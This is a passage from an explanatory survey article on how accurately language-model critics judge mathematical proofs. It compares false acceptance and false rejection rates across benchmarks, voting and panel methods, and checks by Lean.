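| Report every issue and do not fill gaps | 5% | 44% |

The prompts differ in other ways too, so the ban on filling gaps may not fully explain the drop to 5%. The strict prompt also rejected nearly half of the valid proofs.

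Training had a similar effect. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the same model, with the middle prompt, for agreeing with human verdicts. Its false acceptance rate on the 429 proofs fell from 40% to about 7%. They also tested it on a different set of solutions, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones. Before training, the critic passed 67% of the solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong ones. After training, it passed 17% and 10%. For every 100 solutions with right answers that it passed, it passed 66 with wrong answers before training and 60 after. Training had made it much stricter but not much better at telling good solutions from bad. The team suspects that it learned to notice missing justifications and other faults of style.

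### How many flawed proofs get through

The proof about polygons was one of 48 that Mahdavi and colleagues gave to GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. They had generated 24 candidates for each of USAMO problems 5 and 6, the hard ones, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 passed 7, a false acceptance rate of 14.6%. The paper reports GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. The experiment could not measure false rejection because the set contained no valid proofs.

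The 48 proofs cover only two problems, and even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 27%. Still, GPT-5 was a much stronger model than the one that wrote the proofs. A 15% rate also matters more when a system makes many attempts at a problem it can't solve. If each of 24 flawed proofs had an independent 14.6% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 98% of the time.

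*QEDBENCH* is much larger, with 272 university-level problems, five models that wrote proofs and seven that judged them. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counts as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs that the experts failed, Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% and GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest critic, passed 38.0%.

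DeepSeek-V3 shows why critics shouldn't be judged by how many proofs they pass. It passed 72.2% of all proofs, the closest of the seven critics to the experts' figure, and *QEDBENCH* counts this as the best alignment in strictness. But its errors partly cancelled out in that figure. It passed 39.6% of the invalid proofs, which added 12.8 percentage points to its pass rate, and failed 12.3% of the valid ones, which subtracted 8.3 points.

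*QEDBENCH* also tested other explanations for the leniency. The pattern was the same when critics gave a pass or fail instead of a score, so the scoring scale did not cause it. Critics favored proofs by models from their own family by at most about 0.03 points, far too little to explain these rates.

*AdvancedMathBench* has newer critics and harder cases. Its 888 model-written proofs answer undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, and experts read each proof to the end, without stopping at the first mistake. They separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation. This matters because a model's proof often contains a harmless slip before the flaw that sinks it. For seven of the eleven critics, the results convert as follows:

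| Critic | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

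All seven critics had a higher false acceptance rate than false rejection rate, though the gap was small for GPT-5.2. Skill at writing proofs did not guarantee skill at catching flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-best score on the benchmark's undergraduate proof-writing test, yet it passed more than three in five flawed proofs.

For the last column, a second model compared each critic's reasons with the experts' analysis; this model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but rejected only 55.1% for a sound reason, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were based on a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. An author who relied on such a report might fix something harmless and leave the real flaw in place.

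These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the benchmark's developers removed the easy cases. They had another model judge each proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied. So GPT-5.5's 26.7% and GPT-5's 14.6% don't show that the newer model is the worse critic.

### Reference solutions, marking schemes and votes

Mahdavi and colleagues tried giving GPT-5 a correct solution and, separately, taking the majority of five verdicts, but it still passed flawed proofs in both cases.

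Majority voting can fail because it discards correct verdicts that are in the minority. When the team read through repeated verdicts by the same critic, they often found that at least one had caught the mistake. Suppose a critic notices a particular flaw in 40% of its readings, independently each time. A majority of five readings will reject the proof only 32% of the time, so voting makes the critic slightly worse. Voting helps only with flaws that the critic catches more than half the time.

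A marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points, seems to help more than a reference solution. Ma and colleagues compared six models from 2024 and 2025 as graders, on the usual scale from 0 to 7. The figures are the average number of points by which each grader exceeded the experts:

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 |
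| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 |

Every grader was too generous without help, and the marking scheme removed most of the excess. One reason may be that a reference solution shows what a good proof looks like but not how many marks to deduct for a missing piece. *QEDBENCH* found that replacing one rubric with a stricter one hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. Both results can hold because having a marking scheme could matter a great deal even if its exact wording makes little difference.

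More recent evidence is less encouraging about marking schemes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) evaluated 20 models as graders. For their main test, they took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors in them, each chosen to lose a certain number of points. Two experts checked the 48 altered solutions. The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalizes large differences in grade more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53.

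The models often deducted too little for the planted errors. With full information, Gemini 3 Pro over-graded by 1.35 points on average, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Kimi K2.5 by 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash under-graded by 0.69. Taking the most common of 16 grades barely changed these averages, and Gemini's rose to 1.38. The team had set the models to vary little between attempts, so the 16 grades were probably similar.

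These solutions may be unusually likely to fool a grader, because most of the text is a correct, polished proof that largely agrees with the reference solution. The grades don't convert to a false acceptance rate, because a grader that gives 4 points to a proof worth 2 has over-graded it without passing it.

Ospanov and colleagues found a method that reduced the bias. The model writes an argument for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair each argument is, making more attempts for the promising grades. Gemini's excess fell to 0.34 points and Kimi's to 0.20, but Qwen went from grading 1.73 points too high to 0.98 points too low. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used for a new theorem.

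### Newer critics and what their scores imply

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four more recent models in October 2026 on two outside benchmarks. IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 human-graded proofs for 30 Olympiad-level problems, and only fully correct proofs count as valid. The other benchmark is *Hard2Verify*. The scores are balanced accuracies, and the sum of the two error rates follows from them:

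| Critic | IMO-GradingBench | Sum of error rates | *Hard2Verify* | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.7% | 38.6% | 83.1% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 36.4% | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% | 29.2% | 86.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 33.6% | 85.5% | 29.0% |

Take Claude Fable 5.1's 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench. With A for the false acceptance rate and R for the false rejection rate, as before,

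A + R = 2 × (1 − 0.854) = 0.292.

If the false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal, each would be 14.6%, but either could be as high as 29.2%. GPT-5 also scored 85.4% on the USAMO proofs, but that was plain accuracy on a set with only flawed proofs, so the two scores aren't comparable.

For comparison, the figures for GPT-5.5 on *AdvancedMathBench* give a balanced accuracy of 76.1%. The newer models may well be better critics, but the gap doesn't measure progress, because the proofs are different and *AdvancedMathBench* selected its proofs for difficulty.

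#### Recovering both error rates for one critic

Balanced accuracy and the share of proofs a critic accepts together determine both error rates. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report both figures for a small critic with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels on the steps of short solutions to problems with a final answer. On IMO-GradingBench it accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, and its balanced accuracy was 57.0%. Accepted proofs are either valid ones that it rightly passed or invalid ones that it wrongly passed, so

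0.3(1 − R) + 0.7A = 0.79.

The balanced accuracy gives

(1 − R) + (1 − A) = 2 × 0.57 = 1.14,

which means that 1 − R = A + 0.14. Putting this into the first equation gives A + 0.042 = 0.79. So A is about 0.75, and R is about 0.11. The critic passed roughly three quarters of the flawed proofs and failed about one valid proof in nine.

This assumes that the critic gave a readable verdict on every proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong, so it lowers the balanced accuracy even though the critic didn't accept the proof. If a share u of the critic's answers was unreadable, equally often for valid and invalid proofs, it would have accepted a share 0.748 − 0.3u of the invalid proofs. But u can't be more than about 6.6%, or the accepted and unreadable answers on valid proofs would add up to more than 100%. Even at that limit, the critic would have accepted about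 73% of the invalid proofs.

A critic this lenient is little help in choosing between proofs. When the team sampled 16 attempts at a problem and picked one that the critic accepted, the chosen proof was correct 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% when picking at random.

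## When critics reject valid proofs

The strict prompt that cut Qwen3-30B's false acceptance rate to 5% also led it to reject 44% of the valid proofs. Some of those rejections were probably based on faults that did not exist. Others may have come from disagreement over how much a proof can leave out, but a bare verdict of "invalid" doesn't show which reason applied.

### Errors, gaps and omissions

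A step is an error if it is false or does not follow from what comes before it. A missing justification is a gap if the intended reader could not supply it without real work, and a conventional omission if the reader can supply it at once. Apart from trivial slips, errors and gaps make a proof invalid, but conventional omissions do not. Whether a missing justification counts as a gap therefore depends on the intended reader, and critics and benchmarks assume different readers.

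Here is a standard proof that √2 is irrational:

> Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Write a = 2k. Then b² = 2k², so b is even too. This contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor.

The proof doesn't explain why a must be even if a² is. One line would be enough to show this, since the square of an odd number 2m + 1 is 2(2m² + 2m) + 1, which is odd. Few mathematicians would write this line down, but in the first weeks of a course on proofs it may be what students have to show.

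| What the grader penalizes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Errors only | Valid |
| Errors, and gaps a mathematician could not fill at once | Valid |
| Any step without a stated reason | Invalid |

The strictest grader's objection has some merit, because the same argument with 4 in place of 2 "proves" that √4 is irrational. It goes from a² = 4b² to the claim that 4 divides a², and then to the claim that 4 divides a. The last step is invalid, since 4 divides 2² but not 2. Both proofs omit the justification for this step, and a grader has to look for one to find out that it exists only for 2.

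Critics also confuse the categories in ways that make them too lenient. Ma and colleagues found that their own grader often mistook a false general claim for a missing justification and gave the proof partial credit, although its whole method depended on the claim.

Benchmarks differ on how complete a proof must be to count as valid. *AdvancedMathBench* treats small omitted justifications, and even minor algebraic mistakes, as recoverable. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, followed guidelines on which omissions a correct proof could contain, so that they would not grade too strictly. IMO-GradingBench counts only proofs with full marks as valid, while the tests on ProofBench described earlier also accepted 6 points out of 7. If a critic rejects a proof that lost one point for a thin justification, it is therefore right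 under the full-marks rule but has made a false rejection under the 6-point rule.

### Unstated conventions in research proofs

Sun tested critics on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a challenge built on questions from mathematicians' own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

Sun's own critic is a GPT-5.4 agent. It splits a proof into small steps and marks each one "open". For each step, it writes a fuller derivation and lists what the step takes from the proof, what it takes from the literature and what is routine. A step becomes "verified" only if every outside result it uses has a proof or a precise source. To call a step "flawed", the agent must name a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it then separately tries to overturn its own objection. It passes a proof only when it has verified every step.

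Sun compared this agent with three simpler uses of the same model. The counts are averages over three runs:

| Critic | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18% | 10% |
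| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 27% | 0% |

A critic was counted as catching an invalid proof only if it also pointed to a faulty step, so the simpler critics' false acceptance rates may include some proofs that they rejected for the wrong reason. All three critics repeatedly accepted one particular invalid proof. They also rejected valid proofs for gaps that did not exist, or because the text followed a standard convention without stating it.

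The agent and the sentence-by-sentence critic each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The agent's advantage was that it caught one more invalid proof, but it also rejected one more valid one.

The agent's three false rejections came from two problems. One concerns subgroups of semisimple Lie groups, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists assume these Lie groups are linear, meaning they consist of matrices, but the general definition does not require it. The agent would not add this assumption and could not finish. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of a reference solution, the agent verified the proof.

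The other two rejected proofs answer the same problem, and both invert the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem says only that the matrix is positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal, as in the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Experts take for granted that matrices in this setting have positive diagonals. Sun describes such rejections as pedantic, but the agent was arguably right, because the problem as stated allows cases where the proofs divide by zero. If those two proofs counted as invalid, the agent would have falsely rejected only one of nine valid proofs.

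Twenty-one proofs are too few to estimate the agent's error rates precisely. Even if the proofs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 0% to 31% for false acceptance and 6% to 61% for false rejection. Several proofs answer the same question, so the real uncertainty is larger. The agent gave identical verdicts in all three runs, which shows that it is consistent, but repeating the test on the same proofs does not reduce this uncertainty.

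The agent's perfect record on invalid proofs did not hold up either. Sun shortened the one that all the simpler critics had wrongly accepted, added the missing assumption about linearity, and ran the agent on it ten times. The agent accepted the proof once. When it called the crucial step flawed, it objected that the step contradicted something established earlier, but the step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction.

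Contamination is also a problem, because the proofs and much discussion of them are online. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked only to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that it had learned from the online material, which would make these proofs a poor test of it. Otherwise, a one-line prompt did better than the agent.

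### A model among teaching assistants

Course conventions cause similar trouble. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined 30 students' answers to the hardest proof question in one assignment from an undergraduate course at the border of computer science and economics. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, each graded every answer against the same rubric. The system used two copies of the model to grade independently and a third to choose between their grades.

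The question had five parts. For the quality of the solution, the figures give the share of answers to which both graders assigned the same rubric item:

| Graders compared | All parts | Last part |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate assistant | 87% | 93% |
| Graduate assistant and model | 67% | 33% |
| Undergraduate assistant and model | 63% | 33% |

The later parts built on the earlier ones, so a grader had to decide how much an early mistake should count against later work. This may explain why agreement with the model fell sharply.

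When the model and an assistant disagreed, the model had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistant did. The model also lowered grades for skipped steps that the course allowed students to skip. Sometimes it lowered grades because an approach differed from the instructor's solution, which has no bearing on whether a proof is valid.

But the assistants were not always right. Mahinpei and colleagues found that when two assistants disagreed, one had often missed an error. These figures don't give a false rejection rate, because the study has no independent verdict on who was right and a rubric item is not a verdict on whether a proof is valid. They suggest that a critic can read a proof accurately and reject it even though it meets the course's standard. Telling the model which steps students may skip might prevent some of these rejections, but the study did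 not test this.

### Flagging errors in research papers

If a critic points to a specific error, someone can check whether the error is real. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* is designed to produce specific objections. A model rewrites a proof as a set of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each module separately, and a last stage drops objections too minor for the chosen level of strictness.

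One test had GPT-5.4 mini look for errors in 100 mathematics papers posted on arXiv between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later disclosed a total of 109 errors. When the flags from eight runs were pooled, the modular method found more of the known errors than an ordinary reading of the paper did, but each still missed roughly 40% of them. Both also raised several flags per paper that matched no known error.

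Precision, the share of flags that are real errors, was low on these papers. The measured value may understate the true precision, because authors disclose only the mistakes they know about and some unmatched flags may be correct. The matching also compared only locations, which could inflate precision by giving a critic credit for flagging the right lemma for the wrong reason.

A smaller test avoids both problems. It uses 16 AI-written research proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, on which expert referees agreed. Their reports describe 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the modular method found 66% of these errors with a precision of 77%, compared with 54% and 76% for an ordinary reading. With either method, nearly a quarter of the flags matched no error the referees had found. The test can't give a useful false rejection rate, because it has only three correct proofs and a false flag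 on a flawed proof doesn't make rejecting that proof wrong.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports a better experience. The mathematician used AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a co-author had already noticed it and the theorem still seems to hold. This evidence is anecdotal, because even if only 80% of such flags were correct, five out of five would still be right about a third of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. But the post rightly points out that checking a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2 takes minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

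A critic may correctly flag a mistake in a paper whose main result still holds. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran their critic on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after the corrections. An author would want to see all of those flags, but rejecting all 11 preprints would have misled a reader who only wanted to know whether to believe the theorems.

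### The strictness trade-off

One way to adjust a critic's strictness is to run it several times and reject the proof if at least a chosen share of the runs reject it. Lowering that share can add rejections but never remove any, so the false acceptance rate falls or stays the same and the false rejection rate rises or stays the same.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, measured an extreme version, in which a single objection is enough. Their critic reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as one reading finds an error. They tried this with GPT-5-mini on the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. The false acceptance rate for one reading follows from the balanced F1 they report:

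| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 34% | 8.3% |
| Up to seven readings | 18.4% | 15.0% |

The stricter method looks as though it nearly doubled false rejections. But when Huang and colleagues reviewed a sample of valid-labelled proofs that critics had rejected, many turned out to have real flaws that the annotators had missed:

| Critic | Critical flaw | Minor issue | Nonsense objection |
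|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If the 20 cases for GPT-5-mini are typical, its 15% false rejection rate consists of 7.5 percentage points of flaws that the annotators missed, 4.5 points of minor issues and only 3 points of nonsense. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's false rejections were real mistakes by the model. The team was reviewing its own method's output and looked only at rejections, so someone else should repeat the audit. Still, if a strong critic has a false rejection rate of a few percent, that may be due more to the labels than to the critic.

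Nie and colleagues cap the false rejection rate, because rejecting a valid proof may mean losing a discovery, and then look for the lowest false acceptance rate under that cap. They compared a vote over 16 readings with a two-stage method. The first stage proposes possible errors in the whole proof and in its parts. The second examines each proposed error and labels it unreal, minor or substantial, and only a substantial error can lead to rejection. The idea is that checking a specific proposed error is easier than finding one.

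The table gives false acceptance rates for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the team chose deliberately. Each cell lists the rate for voting first, then the rate for the two-stage method.

| Cap on false rejection | Putnam100 | *Hard2Verify* | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% / 100% | 39.1% / 16.8% | 70.5% / 49.6% |
| 5% | 61.6% / 29.6% | 30.8% / 15.3% | 64.1% / 42.0% |
| 10% | 54.5% / 22.1% | 24.4% / 15.3% | 51.2% / 39.2% |

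Each column shows the trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection. Comparing the first figure with the second shows that a better method can lower false acceptance without allowing more false rejections. Both methods would probably do worse in practice, because the team chose each threshold on the same proofs it used to measure the rates. On Putnam100, differences in style may also have helped the critics, because the valid proofs come from official solutions and the invalid ones from models.

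A critic with a low average rate of false rejection can also have a high rate on the hardest problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a critic without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter.

### When several critics must all approve

Suppose k critics read a proof, and the proof passes only if all of them approve. Let each critic have false acceptance rate A and false rejection rate R, and suppose for now that they err independently.

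An invalid proof passes only if every critic misses the problem, which has probability A · A · … · A. A valid proof passes only if every critic approves it, which has probability (1 − R)ᵏ. So the panel's rates are

false acceptance rate = Aᵏ,

false rejection rate = 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ.

With A = 30%, R = 5% and k = 3, the false acceptance rate falls to 0.3³ = 2.7%, while the false rejection rate rises to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The sum of the two rates drops from 35% to 17%.

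Accepting a proof only if every critic accepts it works best with lenient critics. On *AdvancedMathBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1% of invalid proofs and rejected 3.6% of valid ones. Three independent critics with those rates would together accept 23.9% of invalid proofs and reject 10.4% of valid ones, a large improvement. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7% of invalid proofs and rejected 21.1% of valid ones. Three independent critics with those rates would accept only 1.9% of invalid proofs but reject 50.9% of valid ones, and their balanced accuracy would be lower than one critic's.

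Larger panels need critics that almost never reject valid proofs. If any one of 16 independent readings can reject a proof, keeping the panel's false rejection rate below 10% requires R to be below about 0.66%. When Nie and colleagues applied this rule with 16 readings, both of their models exceeded the 10% cap on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. On *Hard2Verify*, however, GPT-5-mini caught 82.9% of invalid proofs under the same rule without rejecting any valid ones.

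#### Shared blind spots

Critics do not err independently, and the formula for false acceptance fails badly when they miss the same flaws. Return to A = 30% and R = 5%, but suppose that 20% of invalid proofs contain a flaw that none of the critics can see. To bring the overall rate to 30%, each critic must then miss 12.5% of the other invalid proofs, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If all three must approve, the false acceptance rate is

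0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%,

instead of 2.7%. If the critics' false rejections are still independent, the panel's false rejection rate is 14.3% as before. The two rates now add up to 34.4%, hardly better than the 35% for a single critic. A fourth critic would leave false acceptance at about 20% and raise false rejection to 18.5%.

Panel members can also reject the same valid proofs, in which case the panel rejects fewer valid proofs than the formula predicts. Sun's agent rejected the same three valid proofs in every run. Requiring all three runs to approve would have left its false rejection rate at 27%, whereas the formula gives 62%.

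When one model reads the same proof several times, its readings are especially likely to share errors. Ospanov and colleagues describe a case in which a model's repeated grades for one proof were so close together that no vote among them could have corrected the model's bias.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models made the same mistakes on a classification task. With an average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges, k judges carry about as much information as

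k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. More to the point for a panel that must be unanimous, all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independence would predict fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

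Neither of those experiments used proofs, so the numbers may not carry over. But four leading models all mislabel some of the same proofs, so a panel of those four would have misjudged them too.

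## When the critic and the checker disagree

The labels on those proofs came from Lean and a second model, not from human graders. When four leading critics all contradict a label, they may all be making the same mistake, or the label may be wrong. Several studies from 2026 had a critic and Lean judge the same material, so we can ask which was right when they disagreed.

To prove that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1, a model wrote n = dk and used the fact that x − y always divides xᵏ − yᵏ, with x = 2ᵈ and y = 1. The proof is valid, but Lean rejected it because the code called the library theorem by a name that the installed version of Mathlib did not recognize. A critic that read only the prose would have been right to accept it.

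### Proofs written in prose and in Lean at once

The example comes from the experiment in which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues paired prose steps with Lean steps. They started with about 17,800 theorems that already had Lean statements, many of them chosen for difficulty. For each theorem, a Claude model wrote one proof, giving each sentence with the Lean code for the same step. The model got no feedback from Lean because it would have used that feedback to repair its mistakes, and the team wanted to collect those mistakes to train critics.

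Lean then checked the code. Steps before the first failing step counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. A second model call reviewed the result. If the code had compiled, the model checked that the prose matched it. If the code had failed over minor syntax, the model could patch it once without changing the mathematics. Otherwise, it identified the first bad step and assigned it one of ten error classes. It discarded ill-posed problems and proofs whose prose and code disagreed.

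A failing label therefore means that Lean rejected the code and a model attributed the rejection to more than syntax. *Magenta* (2026), a system that uses failed Lean checks to revise a solution, also relies on a model to determine whether the mathematics was wrong or a correct argument was badly coded.

### A table that reads both ways

After some filtering, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had 6,370 proofs that passed and 6,637 that failed. They gave a sample of 100 to Claude Opus 5, which looked for the first error in each without seeing the labels. It returned 99 usable answers:

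| Label from Lean | Opus 5 found no error | Opus 5 found an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 51 | 1 | 52 |
| Failed | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Total | 71 | 28 | 99 |

The error rates depend on which of the two is taken as the truth:

| Taken as the truth | Method being judged | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Lean labels | 20/71 (28%) | 1/28 (4%) |
| Lean labels | Opus 5 | 1/52 (2%) | 20/47 (43%) |

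The same 21 disagreements could mean that Lean is too strict or that the critic is too lenient. Both explanations are plausible because formal pipelines often reject valid proofs and critics often accept flawed ones.

None of these figures is a general error rate. The sample was stratified, so its designers chose how much of each kind of proof to include, and that choice affects the two rates in the first row. If the sample had held 900 passed and 100 failed proofs, and Opus 5 had disputed the same share of each, Lean's apparent false rejection rate would drop from 28% to 5% and its apparent false acceptance rate would rise from 4% to 23%. About half the proofs in the full pool had passed, but that share depends on which theorems were chosen. In the final corpus, 75% of the proofs from one large source failed, compared with 6% of those from another.

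The Lean code was also a first attempt. A pipeline that revised its code after each error message would turn many of these failures into passes, surely including the proof about 2ⁿ − 1. The 28% therefore partly measures how well a Claude model wrote Lean without being able to test it.

Nor can the 20 disputed failures simply be counted as Lean's mistakes, because Opus 5 makes mistakes too. On Olympiad proofs graded by people, its two error rates add up to 36.4%. It disputed only 2% of the passed proofs here, so suppose that its false rejection rate is 2% and its false acceptance rate 34.4%. If x of the 47 failed proofs are really flawed, it should find errors in about

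0.656x + 0.02(47 − x)

of them. Setting this equal to 27 gives x ≈ 41, which would leave only about 6 sound proofs among the 47. Opus 5's error rates may well be different on these proofs, but the calculation shows how far the answer depends on them.

### Failures of mathematics and failures of code

A second audit gives better evidence. The team showed Opus 5 the flagged step and the steps before it, told it to assume that the earlier steps were correct, and asked whether the flagged step was true and adequately justified. It did this for 30 steps in each of six classes:

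| Class assigned by the second model | Share of all failures | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 28/30 (93%) |
| Misapplied library theorem | 9.2% | 26/30 (87%) |
| Other failure | 9.5% | 26/30 (87%) |
| Misused automation | 13.4% | 23/30 (77%) |
| Unjustified assumption | 21.3% | 13/30 (43%) |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 11.3% | 13/30 (43%) |

The critic accepted 86% of the steps in the top four classes, which concern the formalization, and 43% in the bottom two, which concern the mathematics. Leniency alone would have produced similar shares, so most of the failed steps in the formalization classes were probably mathematically sound. Correcting for a false acceptance rate of 34.4%, as above, lowers the 86% only to about 81%, so it is unlikely that as few as 6 of the 47 failed proofs in the first audit were sound.

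The same correction lowers the 43% to about 14%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the accepted steps in the mathematical classes were correct and the second model had misread a coding failure as a mathematical one. They may be right, but a lenient critic would produce a similar figure. No person checked these steps, and the auditor belongs to the same model family as the models that wrote the proofs.

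The team removed every proof in the formalization classes, which left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The two audited mathematical classes account for about half of the remaining failures. If 43% of their flagged steps are sound, at least a fifth of the failing labels in the final corpus are wrong. Passing labels can be wrong too. A text search found one passed proof in the training data with an explicit `sorry`, and the team did not check for placeholders hidden in earlier results. The labels are still informative, since a small critic trained on them beat one trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks.

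### The 26 proofs that four critics mislabel

For testing, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set aside 100 passed and 100 failed proofs. Three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1) and GPT-5.6 Sol each matched Lean's labels on every step in 72% to 80% of the proofs. In one run of each model, all four matched every label on 128 proofs, and all four mislabelled at least one step in the same 26. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of proofs that all four mislabelled would be less than one.

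A proof counts as mislabelled here if even one step label differs, so the critic's overall verdict may still be right. For example, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the proof about 1,985 numbers but placed the first error one step later than Lean did. The unfinished proof that stopped after defining S is a clearer failure, because all four critics accepted it.

In some of the 26, the leading critics objected to a proof that Lean had accepted. A critic with 4 billion parameters, trained on Lean labels, got eight of the 26 exactly right, and two of those eight were proofs that had passed. For both, Lean had accepted the code and a model had confirmed that the prose matched it, but all four leading critics still objected to something.

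Over three runs, the small critic matched the labels on 29.5% of the 26 cases, compared with 7.7% for the same model before training. This need not mean it is better at mathematics, because its training data followed the same conventions as the test, such as marking the last step of an unfinished argument as incorrect. According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, several of the 26 cases depend on such conventions.

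The small critic was also wrong on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four leading critics labelled correctly. One of these 12 proofs claims that two long expressions in a, b and c are always equal. Lean could not verify the identity, the four leading critics flagged the proof, and the small critic accepted it. Substituting a = b = 1 and c = 2 disproves the identity, since one side is then 44 and the other 47, but no such test can settle the dispute over the proof about 1,985 numbers.

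Wrong labels could explain many of the 26 disagreements. If 43% of the labels on all 100 failed proofs were wrong, as in the audit, a perfect critic would contradict about 43 labels and score about 78%, close to the best critics' actual scores. If only 14% were wrong, a perfect critic would score 93%, and the leading critics would be making real errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report no expert verdicts on the 26 proofs, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

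### Lean evidence on proofs that experts had labelled

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had expert labels for the proofs in *FaithSieve*. GPT-4o wrote proofs for 350 Olympiad problems and 200 university problems, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each proof. When the students disagreed, they went through the proof together until they agreed on a verdict.

The team then compared GPT-5.4 reading the proofs by itself with a system built around the same model. The system splits a proof into small steps and picks out the suspicious ones. It translates their claims into Lean statements and tries to prove or refute them, using a numerical program for plain arithmetic. A Lean result counts only if a model judges that the Lean statement faithfully represents the step. If Lean reaches no result within ten minutes, the step stays unresolved.

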